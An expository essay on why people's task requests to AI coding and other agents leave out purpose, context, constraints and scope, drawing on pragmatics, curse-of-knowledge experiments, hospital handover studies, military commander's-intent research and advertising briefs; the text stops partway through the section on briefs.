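# How people write task requests for AI agents and what they leave unstated

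## What a task request contains and why people leave things out

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can edit files, run commands or send messages. While a chatbot only answers a question, an agent asked to fix a program opens the files, changes them, runs the tests and reports back, sometimes an hour later. A task request is the message, along with any attached files, in which a person asks an agent or another person to do some work. Most task requests include only part of what the requester wants, so the recipient has to work out or guess the rest.

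*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), a study of requests to coding agents, gives an invented example of a developer who types "this crashes on empty input—fix it." A formal bug report on the same fault might also include the steps to reproduce it, the software versions and the expected behavior. The example is a fair one, since 88% of the 718 real first requests the study took from developers' sessions contained only the problem, alone or with a small extra detail such as a link or a date.

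Suppose that the program reads a file of the day's customer orders and returns a list of parcels to ship, and that it crashes when the file is empty. At least three repairs fit the developer's words:

- The program returns an empty list and carries on.
- The program stops with a clear error, such as "no orders in file".
- An earlier step, where the file first arrives, rejects an empty one, so that the crashing code never receives it.

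Any of these fixes would stop the crash, but the right one depends on why the file is empty. If days without orders are normal, the empty list is right, and an error would needlessly wake somebody at night. If an empty file can only mean that the export from the shop has failed, the empty list is the worst choice, because it hides the failure and nobody ships the orders. If staff upload the files by hand, rejecting the file early lets someone who picked the wrong one choose another. The developer probably knows which of these situations holds, but the agent cannot learn it from the request. The request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several different results, only some of which the requester would accept. "Do not hide a failed export" would be an unstated requirement, a condition that the developer never wrote down but that the result must meet for the developer to accept it.

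### Five kinds of omitted content

The developer's omissions fall under five heads.

- Purpose: what the requester wants to bring about, and why. In the example, this decides between the three repairs.
- Context: the facts of the situation in which the result has to work, such as where the file comes from, which other programs use the list, and what "this" refers to.
- Constraints: what the agent must not do, or must leave intact. If the shipping program expects a list, the repair cannot start returning something else.
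- Quality standard: how good the result must be, as distinct from what it must do. A one-line patch may be enough, or the developer may expect a new test and a note in the documentation.
- Scope: where to stop. Five neighbouring functions may have the same fault, and the developer may want all of them repaired or only the one.

These categories overlap ("don't touch other files" is both a constraint and a limit of scope), and researchers divide them differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses goal, context and constraints, and finds that the damage from leaving information out depends on which kind is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds inputs as a fourth kind, for cases like "use the latest dataset" where the agent cannot tell which dataset is meant or where it is. OpenAI advises users of its coding agent Codex to include a goal, context, constraints and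 a "done when" condition, which covers both the quality standard and the stopping point. In research on question answering, "scope" instead means the period, place, population or field that a question covers. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, found this kind of scope missing in 45% of 176 pairs of queries, terminology in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so some users had left out more than one.

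*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of what users have to convey to agents. It lists twelve difficulties, three of which concern information the agent needs from the user: what to achieve, which preferences to respect, and what to do differently next time. In one example, which is close to the empty-input case, an agent fixing a bug might miss that any solution must work with older versions, repair the code but neglect the tests, open a security hole, write something too convoluted to review, or remove unrelated functions. A user could easily leave all of these points out of a short request.

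Bansal and colleagues drew their list of problems from the research literature and their own experience of building agents, and they didn't measure how common each problem is. Their examples also don't make clear whether the user or the agent was responsible for the missing information. In one, a user asks for a business trip and gives the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times, but the agent plans a holiday with scenic flights and a resort far from the meetings. The user could have said more about the purpose, but had already called it a business trip. Their two examples of neglected preferences involve private data and collecting material from a website. In both, the user stated the limit outright and the agent ignored or misread it, so stating a requirement doesn't guarantee a correct result.

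An agent can sometimes recover what the requester left out. A coding agent, for example, can read the rest of the project, and if every neighbouring function returns an empty list for empty input, that is decent evidence for the first repair. Context is usually the easiest of the five to recover. Purpose is harder, since code seldom shows why anyone wanted the program.

### Four reasons for leaving things out

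One reason people leave things out is that they assume the recipient already knows them. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, which means both parties must know something and also know that they share it. If a developer has spent the morning complaining about failed exports, the colleague at the next desk knows about them, but an agent in a new session doesn't. Fluent software makes it easier to forget this. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that users often expect a model to infer missing goals because it seems to reason so well.

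Writers also leave things out because they do not notice that they are missing. Much of what people know about their own work is tacit knowledge, which they use but do not, or cannot easily, put into words. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on 31 first-time users who tried two commercial agents. One participant said of things that are obvious to a person but not to the software, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". In a travel task, many participants preferred to choose flights themselves. Their criteria (frequent-flyer miles, number of stops, time of day) depended on one another in ways they found hard to write as instructions.

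Sometimes people leave a detail out because they have not decided it yet. The developer may never have considered what an empty file means until a repair raises the question. Jo and colleagues argue that people commonly approach an AI system with abstract intentions and make them concrete by working on the task. Their position paper draws on earlier behavioural research and adds little measurement of its own, but it exposes a weakness in the usual remedy of asking a clarifying question to get the missing information, which assumes that the user has an answer. If the user has not decided, an agent that delivers a polished result makes the decision for them, and they may settle for it.

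Finally, the writer may judge the detail not worth writing. Jo and colleagues connect this with present bias, the preference for quick action over slow planning. A judgment made in a hurry can be a mistake, but it can also be correct. In its advice on the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic warns that the model "can't read your mind" and recommends specific instructions, yet tells users to skip the planning stage for a small, clear fix such as a typo.

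The omission looks the same in all four cases to anyone reading the request afterwards, but the remedies differ. A checklist may help a writer who failed to notice something, but it does little for one who has not made up their mind.

### Why leaving things out is normal

A request that stated everything would be strange, and the philosopher Paul Grice explained why in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that speakers in ordinary conversation follow a cooperative principle, under which each contributes what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. His two maxims of quantity are to "make your contribution as informative as is required" and not to make it more informative than that. Grice gave the example of mending a car. If he needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six.

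Grice was less sure of the rule against saying too much, since extra information might only waste time, but he noted that it can also mislead because hearers look for a point in it. A colleague who hears "and don't delete the database" will wonder what prompted the remark. For the same reason, hearers draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If the developer mentions nothing special about empty files, a cooperative listener concludes that the usual treatment will do, which works as long as both have the same idea of what is usual.

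*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) examined how people work out together how much description is enough. Eight pairs of students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, described the figures in order so that the other could arrange a matching row, and both could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, and only 2% of placements were wrong. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating", with two arms stuck out in front, and eventually just called it "the ice skater".

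Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained the pattern by a principle of least collaborative effort. Speaker and listener keep down the total work they both do, from the first attempt until they accept that they have understood each other. Speakers therefore don't simply look for the shortest phrase that will work, or perfect a phrase before saying it. More effort on the first wording means less repair later, but a speaker who is short of time, or who can't tell what the listener will accept, does well to offer something rough and let the listener object. They only need to understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

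That brevity depends on conditions that a task request often lacks. Eight words were enough in the sixth round because the speaker and listener had already completed five rounds and the listener could interrupt. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier experiment in which people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less. A developer who has spent a week with the code may write as if for a sixth-round listener, but an agent in a new session is in the same position as the listener in round one.

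Clark and Brennan compared conversation with letters and email, where the writer can revise before sending and the reader cannot interrupt. Fixing a misunderstanding with the reader's help takes much more effort in letters and email, so writers do better to word them more carefully. A request to an agent looks like chat when the developer types it, but if the agent will work for a long time without contact, the request is more like a letter.

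### When a detail is worth writing

Clark and Brennan describe a trade between the cost of formulating a message and the costs of faults and repairs. A simple rule captures most of it. Let C be the cost of writing a detail, p the chance that the recipient guesses wrong without it, and R the cost of repairing a wrong guess. The detail is worth stating when

C < p × R

A developer might leave the detail "raise an error if the file is empty" out of a request. In a chat, where the developer has asked for only a few lines of code, they see the wrong choice at once and type a correction. In an agent run, they have to read through an hour's changes to find the choice, explain what is wrong and check a second attempt.

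| Invented figures | Quick chat reply | Hour-long agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the detail (C) | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Chance of a wrong guess (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of repair (R) | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Expected cost of leaving it out (p × R) | 9 seconds | 3 minutes |

The developer should leave the detail out of the chat message but include it in the agent's request, even though the wording and the chance of error are the same. Including the detail saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above 50% for the chat (15 seconds divided by 30) or 2.5% for the agent run (15 divided by 600). If the hour of waiting for a second run also counts as lost time, R rises to 70 minutes and the threshold for the agent run drops below 0.5%.

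*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* argues for the same contrast. A poor prompt to a chatbot may require another turn, while a poor prompt to an agent can start a long run with irreversible effects. The study had no chatbot group, so it did not test this comparison. Its participants did feel pressure to get the first prompt right, and one spoke of having to "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect".

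Pu and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide which details to remove from complete requests when they test agents. A language model scores each detail for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and for guessability, both as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the detail's priority is

criticality × (1 − guessability)

The second factor corresponds to p, and criticality corresponds to R. A vital detail scores zero if the agent is certain to guess it. The formula has no term for the effort of writing, which makes sense for researchers who are deleting text, but a user has to make that effort for every detail. Bansal and colleagues add that long instructions can overconstrain an agent and keep it from finding a better solution.

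The rule depends on how well the writer estimates p and R. People tend to overestimate how much a listener shares with them, so they set p too low. R is also hard to estimate: if the agent chooses the empty list and nobody notices, the repair may come after weeks of missed shipments. A well-timed clarifying question can replace a laborious repair with a short answer, though Pu and colleagues point out that questions interrupt the user, delay the work and, in excess, reduce trust. The rule also can't help with details that the writer hasn't noticed or hasn't yet decided.

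The value of p also falls as models improve. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions included in every session) for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Those instructions were general ones, meant for any user. A better model still needs to get facts about a particular business from somewhere, such as whether an empty order file means a quiet day or a failed export.

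## Experiments on how clearly people think they have been understood

To decide whether to include a detail, requesters have to estimate, among other things, how likely the recipient is to guess wrong without it. Psychologists have tested how well people make this kind of estimate. In the usual experiment, one person tries to convey something to another and predicts how often the other will understand, and the experimenter compares the prediction with the result. The predictions are usually too high, but the size of the error varies widely between tasks.

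### Tapped songs and muffled words

The best-known experiment comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford doctoral dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. Students assigned as tappers each picked a song from a list of 25 well-known ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Gizmodo, about fifty students took part, and the tappers expected listeners to recognize about half of the songs. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, listeners named 2.5% of 120 songs, which is three songs, compared with the roughly sixty implied by the tappers' estimate.

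The study is famous but thinly documented. Newton did not publish it in a journal, researchers often cite it through a 1991 work by Griffin and Ross, and most readers learn the figures from popular retellings like these two. The prediction of "about half" may also have been a guess, because a person with no idea of the answer might well say 50%.

Later experiments with muffled speech dealt with that doubt. The researchers recorded common words such as "barn" and filtered out the higher frequencies until few people could recognize them. In the first experiment, 78 undergraduates heard 40 of these words. For half of the words, the students wrote down what they heard and got 19% right. For the other half, they heard the clear word before the muffled version, then estimated how many of their peers would recognize the muffled version alone. Their average estimate was 54%. Whole sentences produced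 the same pattern. When the researchers made the words easier to recognize, the estimates rose and still exceeded the true rate, so people were not just answering "half" because they had no better guess. Telling participants about the bias and asking them to avoid it made no detectable difference, although only seven people gave estimates after that warning.

This is decent support for Newton's general finding, but it does not confirm the 2.5% success rate. That rate is so low mostly because a song is hard to recognize from its rhythm alone, so written requests should not be expected to fail as often.

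### Ambiguous sentences and e-mail

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had 40 speakers each read 16 ambiguous sentences aloud to a listener, trying to convey one particular meaning of each. Twelve were ambiguous in their grammar, like "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man could have the gun. The other four contained a word with two senses, like "letter" in "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses". The experimenters told speakers beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous.

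Listeners misunderstood 39% of the time. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, the University of Chicago's account of the study, adds two further figures, 46% for speakers who wrongly thought they had succeeded and 12% for speakers who wrongly thought they had failed. Schonwlad presents the 46% as a share of all the sentences that speakers believed had got through. That cannot be right, since it would push the overall failure rate above 39% whichever way one counts the 12%. The numbers do fit together if the 46% is a share of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, and the 12% a share of those they understood. For every 100 sentences, that gives:

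| | Speaker thought it succeeded | Speaker thought it failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54 | 7 | 61 |
| Listener misunderstood | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Speakers expected to succeed about 72% of the time and actually succeeded 61% of the time, a much smaller gap than Newton found. When they thought they had failed, they were right in three cases out of four. But they wrongly thought they had succeeded 18 times for every 7 times they wrongly thought they had failed. In *Communication and miscommunication*, Keysar argues from this kind of evidence that misunderstanding is more than random noise, because speakers and listeners routinely start from their own point of view.

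Speakers overrated themselves more on the grammatical ambiguities than on the words with double meanings, even though listeners did better on the grammatical ones. Henly's explanation was that speakers realized no tone of voice would show which kind of "letter" they meant, but with "the man with the gun" they could pause in a suitable place and believe that the pause had made their meaning clear.

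*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on e-mail messages, which give the reader no gesture, emphasis or intonation to go by. People tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by e-mail. The last two experiments traced this to the difficulty of stepping outside one's own perspective. Someone writing a sarcastic line hears the sarcasm while typing it, so the line seems obviously sarcastic to them.

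Sarcasm matters little in most work requests, but emphasis can matter a good deal. "Can you look at the export?" may mean that the recipient should only look, or it may be a polite request to fix it. The writer knows whether "look" is stressed, but the written words don't show it. The e-mail experiments were about tone and emotion, so they are only indirect evidence about missing facts and constraints.

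### Why knowing the answer makes a message seem complete

The cause is usually called the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of judging how something seems to people who don't know what you know. Newton's tappers presumably heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, while the listeners heard only the taps. In the muffled-speech experiments, hearing "barn" once was enough to make the muffled version sound like "barn".

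Rereading a request is a poor safeguard for the same reason. The developer in the earlier example, who wrote "this crashes on empty input—fix it", knows that an empty order file means a failed export. When rereading the request, the developer fills in that fact and understands the sentence as a request to make the failure visible, but the agent has only those seven words and doesn't know about the export.

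Knowing the intended meaning may not fully explain why people overestimate how well they are understood. In a second experiment, Keysar and Henly played recordings of the speakers to people who also knew the intended meanings, and asked which meaning the listener had understood. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate the speakers' success. Keysar suggested that the effort of speaking makes it hard to notice how difficult one's words are for others, and compared the speakers to people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win because they picked the numbers. Yet the students in the muffled-speech experiments also overestimated, though they had not produced the speech themselves. Perhaps people who know a muffled word no longer hear it as ambiguous, but can still find both readings of the sentence about Angela if they think for a moment. If so, a colleague who knows the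 purpose of a request may spot some gaps that its author cannot see, but will miss others.

The curse of knowledge differs from laziness, where a writer sees that a detail is missing and doesn't bother to add it. Keysar and Henly's speakers had nothing to leave out, since the experimenters fixed the words, and their only task was to convey the meaning. The curse also differs from not having decided what you mean. Each speaker had one definite meaning to convey, whereas a requester who has never considered what an empty file means has no answer that could seem obvious to them.

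Outside the laboratory, the curse of knowledge can easily look like laziness. In the invented example used earlier of an hour-long agent run, a detail takes 15 seconds to write, and leaving it out carries a 30% chance of a wrong guess that wastes ten minutes, for an expected loss of three minutes. A developer who believes the chance is 1% expects to lose only six seconds, so they reasonably leave the detail out. Someone reading the request afterwards sees a careless message, but the developer's mistake was in the estimate. Telling the developer to make more effort would not do much good, because they already think they have made enough.

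### Closeness and assumed shared knowledge

In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) suspected that people are worse, not better, at judging what someone knows when they know that person well. They ran three studies, the first on listeners and the other two on speakers.

In the first, a student called the director told another student, the mover, where to move objects in a grid of 16 slots. The director could not see into five of the slots, and the mover knew this. In half of the trials, one of the hidden slots held an object that also matched the director's words. For example, the director might ask for "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse that both could see, while a hidden slot held a toy mouse. Each of the 48 directors worked once with a friend and once with a stranger, for a total of 96 movers. Movers picked up and moved the hidden object in 24%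 of trials when the director was a friend and in 15% when the director was a stranger.

Eye tracking showed that the difference came from how long movers took to correct themselves, which was longer when a friend was giving the instructions. They were about equally likely to glance at a hidden object that fitted the instruction in both conditions (63% with a friend, 65% with a stranger). People seem to start with a self-centred interpretation whoever is speaking, but they check it more carefully with strangers, presumably because they expect strangers to see things differently.

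In the other two studies, speakers tried to convey a chosen meaning with phrases like "What have you been up to?", which could express irritation, friendly interest, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. Four people sat in a circle facing away from each other. Each speaker read out ten phrases, and the other three picked one of four meanings for each, so guessing would average 2.5 out of 10. The speaker then estimated how many phrases each listener had understood. One study had 60 students, in pairs who knew each other well, and the other had 24 married couples.

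Everyone did better than chance. Speakers expected their friend or spouse to do clearly better than the strangers, but friends did only marginally better, and spouses, who had been married for 14 years on average, did not do measurably better. The spouses who listened were also overconfident, rating their confidence at 6.17 out of 10 when their partner spoke and 5.18 when a stranger did. Neither speakers' nor listeners' confidence was related to whether they had communicated successfully.

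The result for spouses is less certain because Savitsky and colleagues analysed the data by session, and 24 couples made only 12 sessions, too few to rule out a modest advantage for married couples. There is stronger evidence that expectations rose with closeness much faster than success did. The study doesn't show that friendship makes communication worse, and Savitsky and colleagues note that friends may feel freer to ask when they are confused. A chef and a sous-chef who have worked together for years may well understand each other from a raised eyebrow, because their work allows only a few possible messages. Problems arise when people bring the same confidence to a subject where they haven't built up that shared knowledge.

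This implies that, at work, feeling on the same wavelength as a colleague is weak evidence of common ground. Having discussed last week's failed exports with a colleague is better evidence that they know about them than having got on well for years. A developer who has used the same coding agent every day for months may come to feel something similar towards it, though this is an extrapolation because Savitsky and colleagues studied only people. The developer would have even less reason for the feeling if the agent started each session with no record of earlier ones.

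People can overestimate how well they are understood even when they know that the listener lacks the necessary knowledge. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes an experiment that began with 240 native Mandarin speakers, who worked in pairs with 12 ambiguous phrases. The speakers also overestimated how well Americans would understand what they said in Chinese, even though they had been told that these listeners knew no Chinese. The Americans thought they had understood far more than they had.

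### Interns handing over their patients

The laboratory tasks are all somewhat artificial, but Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, studied doctors doing their real jobs. When a shift changes on a hospital ward, the doctor going home has to tell the doctor coming on duty what matters about each patient. Like a task request, a handover passes responsibility for work to someone who was not there for the earlier part.

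The study followed pediatric interns, doctors in their first year of training, at the University of Chicago. After a handover, the researchers asked the outgoing intern to predict what the incoming intern would name as the most important information about each patient, and the reasons behind it. They then asked the incoming intern to name the most important things the outgoing intern had conveyed, and the reasons behind them. Both also rated how well the handover had gone. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients. Interns could consult the written handover notes while they answered, so they did not have to rely on memory.

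In 60% of cases, the outgoing intern had not got across the piece of information they considered most important, although they believed they had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of items. Both still rated the handovers highly.

Success depended strongly on the type of information:

| Type of item | Successfully communicated |
|---|---|
| Advice on what to do if something happens | 69% |
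| Something to do | 65% |
| A fact to know | 38% |

To give invented examples, "check the blood result at midnight" is a task, "if the fever comes back, call the specialist" is advice for a possible event, and "she reacted badly to the last drug" is a fact. The incoming doctor has to work out when a fact will matter and what to do about it. The outgoing doctor has already done this and may not notice the step is missing. In the developer's case, "an empty file means the export failed" is a fact, and "if the file is empty, stop and report an error" is an instruction. But the study did not assign items to types at random. Instructions may be easier to recognize as important, so rewording a fact as an instruction might help less than you would expect from the table.

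The headline figure measures whether two doctors agreed on what was most important. An incoming intern could have heard the critical fact but ranked something else above it. That is still a failure of a sort, since the outgoing doctor wanted the point to stand out, but it is milder than never having received the information. The 52 interviews were 59% of those eligible at a single hospital, and the missing ones may have differed. The study also cannot separate the curse of knowledge from tiredness, because the outgoing interns had just worked through the night.

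Keysar, who co-wrote the study, drew a stronger conclusion in UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010). One might expect less miscommunication where the stakes are high, Keysar said, "but the opposite is true". The study can't support this claim because it didn't compare high-stakes handovers with low-stakes ones. It does show that high stakes were not enough to prevent miscommunication.

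### Whether questions from the listener would fix it

One objection to most of these experiments is that they stopped people from doing things they do constantly in real conversation. Tappers could not hum, speakers could not rephrase, and listeners could not ask "which man had the gun?" When Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs let students talk as much as they liked, the students misplaced only 2% of their abstract figures. Perhaps speakers are overconfident only because they are used to listeners who will stop them when something is unclear. If so, the experiments removed what normally makes their confidence reasonable.

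According to the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, Keysar and Henly acknowledged that their speakers had to read out given sentences, and that people might largely avoid such ambiguities when they choose their own words, though they thought this unlikely. A freer task gave somewhat more encouraging results. In *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, two people took turns giving and following instructions to move objects around a grid. They tended to copy the sentence form their partner had just used, which saves effort, but they also made some effort to make their instructions less ambiguous. Swapping roles at every turn may have helped by reminding speakers of the listener's position, a reminder that someone who only writes requests does not get.

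The hospital study also bears on this objection, because the interns were free to ask questions. UChicago Medicine describes handovers of 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room, supervised by more experienced doctors. Many hospitals have much less organized handovers. Even under these conditions, the freedom to ask questions was not enough, and listeners did not take in the most important item more than half the time.

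One reason may be that listeners have to notice a problem before they can ask about it. Keysar and Henly's listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. Other experiments found that Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of a distant Chinese language, because Spanish felt familiar. A nearly clear message can therefore be riskier than an incomprehensible one, which at least prompts a question. In the task with the abstract figures, both students were working towards one matching row, so they could tell at once when a description fitted nothing on the table. A handover has no such test, so the incoming intern leaves with a coherent account of the patient and nothing to show that it differs from the outgoing intern's.

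Ratings of how well an exchange went don't help much in finding such gaps, because a friendly, fluent exchange can leave both people satisfied even when something was missed. An article in HealthManagement (2013) reports on questionnaires that incoming and outgoing nurses filled in after handovers. Their ratings of effectiveness correlated more strongly with feeling positive about the handover (0.73 and 0.66) than with having all the information they needed (0.52 and 0.49).

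The hospital study had no comparison group of interns who were forbidden to ask questions, so it does not show that questions are useless. Without them, the failure rate might have been far higher than 60%. The research as a whole also comes from few independent teams. Keysar is an author of the ambiguous-sentence, closeness and hospital studies, and Nicholas Epley of the closeness and e-mail studies. The muffled-speech experiments are useful partly because they came from a different group and used a different method.

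## Military orders, advertising briefs and crowd-work instructions

Armies, advertisers and companies that post small jobs online all rely on written requests to people who will do the work later, mostly out of the writer's sight. They differ on what the writer must state and what the recipient may decide. Researchers have used very different methods to measure how well writers and recipients agree, and the best direct evidence comes from armies.

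### Why orders state the purpose and leave the method open

A battle plan can go out of date within hours, and the people carrying it out may be unable to reach whoever wrote it. Western armies therefore add a short statement called the commander's intent to their orders. In the US Army it usually covers the purpose of the operation, the key tasks that the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of high ground, and the end state, which is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. Commanders are supposed to keep the statement to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember, and to let subordinates choose the method. Field Marshal Slim issued many orders in his own name, but the intention paragraph was the one part he always wrote himself, according to *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009).

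Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge until noon, but arrives to find the bridge destroyed. The orders are now useless. If they had included the reason, "so that the supply column can cross the river", the commander could look for a ford and guard that instead.

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, describe an order as "at time T, in situation S1, carry out procedure P", and point out that by time T the situation may be S2, which nobody planned for. In a field study they cite, technicians worked with an expert system, a program meant to guide them through a problem, and the correct route to a solution departed from the planned procedure in 78% of cases. They also cite research on nuclear power plants, where some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, while others departed from the rules without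 knowing enough to reach the goal. Leaving the method open makes rigid rule-following less likely, and stating the purpose helps people depart from the rules sensibly.

The Prussian army gave its officers a lot of room to depart from orders. In a story that Stewart retells, an officer excused a tactical mistake by saying he had followed his superior's order, which he had been trained to treat as the king's own. Prince Frederick Charles supposedly replied that the king had made him a major because he would know when not to obey.

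When companies are free to choose their own methods, though, sensible decisions made separately can interfere with one another, because neighbouring units depend on each other's timing. American commanders therefore keep tight control over the landing phase of an air assault, when many units must act in step, and much looser control over a pursuit.

### What commanders put in an intent statement

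In the early 1990s the decision researcher Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 intent statements that American commanders had written for brigade and battalion exercises. Stewart reports that Klein, with the help of experienced officers, proposed seven components for such statements. The invented examples on the right apply these components to the case of the developer whose program crashes on an empty order file.

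| Klein's component | Invented example for the coding task |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission (higher-level goals) | Every paid order ships the same day |
| Mission objective (image of the desired outcome) | Staff see a warning when the file is empty |
| Plan sequence | Reproduce the crash, repair it, run the tests |
| Rationale for the plan | A day without orders is very rare |
| Key decisions | If the shipping program has to change too, ask first |
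| Anti-goals | A failed export that looks like a quiet day |
| Constraints and considerations | The shipping program expects a list |

Klein's list largely overlaps with the five kinds of omitted content described earlier, but it usefully adds the anti-goal, an outcome the commander does not want. Unlike a constraint, which rules out a particular action, an anti-goal rules out a result however it comes about, so the developer doesn't have to think of every repair that would hide a failed export.

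Few commanders came close to covering the whole list. Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome, but only 8 gave any higher-level goals, although American officers are expected to understand the plan two levels up. Even fewer gave anti-goals. More than a third of the content repeated the plan given elsewhere in the same orders, even though an intent statement is mainly meant to explain the purpose.

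Klein suspected that the exercises were partly to blame because they included no activity by divisions or corps, so there may not have been much of a higher-level mission to describe. Stewart suggests a difference in national habits instead. When researchers asked Australian and British officers what an intent statement should contain, the purpose ranked third and fourth in importance. In the American statements it ranked seventh out of eight. But the surveys recorded opinions, while Klein counted what commanders had written. American officers might well give the same answers in a survey and still leave the purpose out of their orders, perhaps because they are sure everyone knows it.

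### How often company commanders matched the intent

Shattuck and Woods studied four US Army battalions to test whether an intent statement works when the plan breaks down. Each battalion commander received an order from the level above and, with a staff, wrote a battalion order that included an intent statement. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander, who could then correct any misunderstandings.

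The researchers then devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said how they expected their company commanders to respond. The company commanders thought aloud on video as they decided. The battalion commanders then watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched what they had expected.

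With 16 company commanders and two surprises each, there were 32 episodes:

| Outcome | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, with sound reasoning | 11 | 34% |
| Matched by coincidence | 3 | 9% |
| Accepted, although substantially different | 3 | 9% |
| Did not match | 15 | 47% |

The battalion commanders accepted 17 responses, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods counted only 11, leaving out six. Three of the six were coincidences in which the company commander misread the information and stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted. In the other three, the response was quite different from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

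Stewart objects to leaving out those last three. If an intent statement allows a range of solutions, a subordinate who picks an unexpected one within that range has understood it. Counting the three gives 14 of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 mismatches might also have been acceptable, but the battalion commanders were comparing each response with their own and did not have to say whether they would have accepted it. The same problem arises in judging an agent's work. A developer who expected a warning message might be equally happy with an error that stops the program, so a test that accepts only the expected repair would overstate the misunderstanding.

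Even by the most generous of these counts, the commanders disagreed in nearly half the episodes after a formal order, a written statement of intent and a briefing back. The exact rate is less certain because each battalion commander set the standard for eight episodes, a quarter of the total. One commander who was unusually hard to understand or unusually strict could have changed the rate substantially.

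It is also hard to say whether the writers or the readers were responsible. Successful company commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognized that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. The unsuccessful ones generally did not mention the intent statement. Some got the tactics wrong, a few would not act without more information, and others stuck to their assigned mission while a crisis next to them endangered the whole operation. Shattuck and Woods considered the intent statements sufficient to deal with both surprises, which would put most of the blame on the readers.

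However, many of the intent statements made the readers' job harder by describing the method in specific steps, which are little use once one of them becomes impossible. The investigators who judged the statements sufficient had also designed the surprises and knew what a good response looked like, so the curse of knowledge may have made the statements look clearer to them than they were.

Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders did not clearly do better, though their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. Sixteen people are too few to rule out an effect, but the result resembles the earlier finding that married couples did not do measurably better than strangers.

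### Knowing what the commander does not want

*Command Intent*, a collection edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), includes a review by Stewart of eight attempts to measure shared intent. One took place during an exercise with a headquarters spread over several countries. More than 100 staff marked statements about the operation as true or false in light of the commander's intent, and they were right 70% of the time. Guessing alone would give 50%, so if they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 40%.

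Teams that were organizationally closer to the commander were better at spotting false statements but no better at recognizing true ones. Stewart suggests that spotting false statements takes a deeper grasp of the unstated part of the intent, because orders concentrate on what the commander wants. That fits Klein's finding that anti-goals were the component commanders included least often. People who work near the commander can learn these anti-goals in other ways.

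Sharing a location mattered much less. Accuracy did not differ between sites, except that it was lower in countries where English was not the first language. Staff there were just as confident as everyone else, so they presumably did not realize they had understood less.

In an Australian experiment that Stewart also reviews, commanders and their subordinates separately ranked four possible responses to an event. In one scenario, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with their superior. Colleagues may misread an order in the same way, so asking one how they read it is a weak check. The sample was too small for formal analysis, so the experiment illustrates this pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

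### Advertising briefs

A company that wants an advertising campaign sends its agency a brief, which has to say what the campaign should achieve and whom it should reach. The company leaves the creative idea to the agency. This is similar to the division between purpose and method in military orders. One marketer quoted in Vafeas's *Client–Agency Briefing* said it took a conscious effort to stick to the problem and leave the solution to the agency, because otherwise "what am I paying them for?"

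The most widely quoted figures on briefs come from BetterBriefs, a project started by two Australian strategists, Matt Davies and Pieter-Paul von Weiler. Its 2021 survey covered 944 marketers and 786 people working in agencies, according to Campaign Canada. *One third of marketing budgets could be wasted* (IPA, 2021) reports a wide gap between what marketers and agencies think of marketers' briefs. *79% marketers feel good about writing briefs, only 6% of agencies agree* (Marketing-Interactive, 2025) reports similar results from a second BetterBriefs survey, which had 1,034 respondents in 54 countries. MediaPost gives figures for a similar question that the ANA, an association of American advertisers, asked in 2015.

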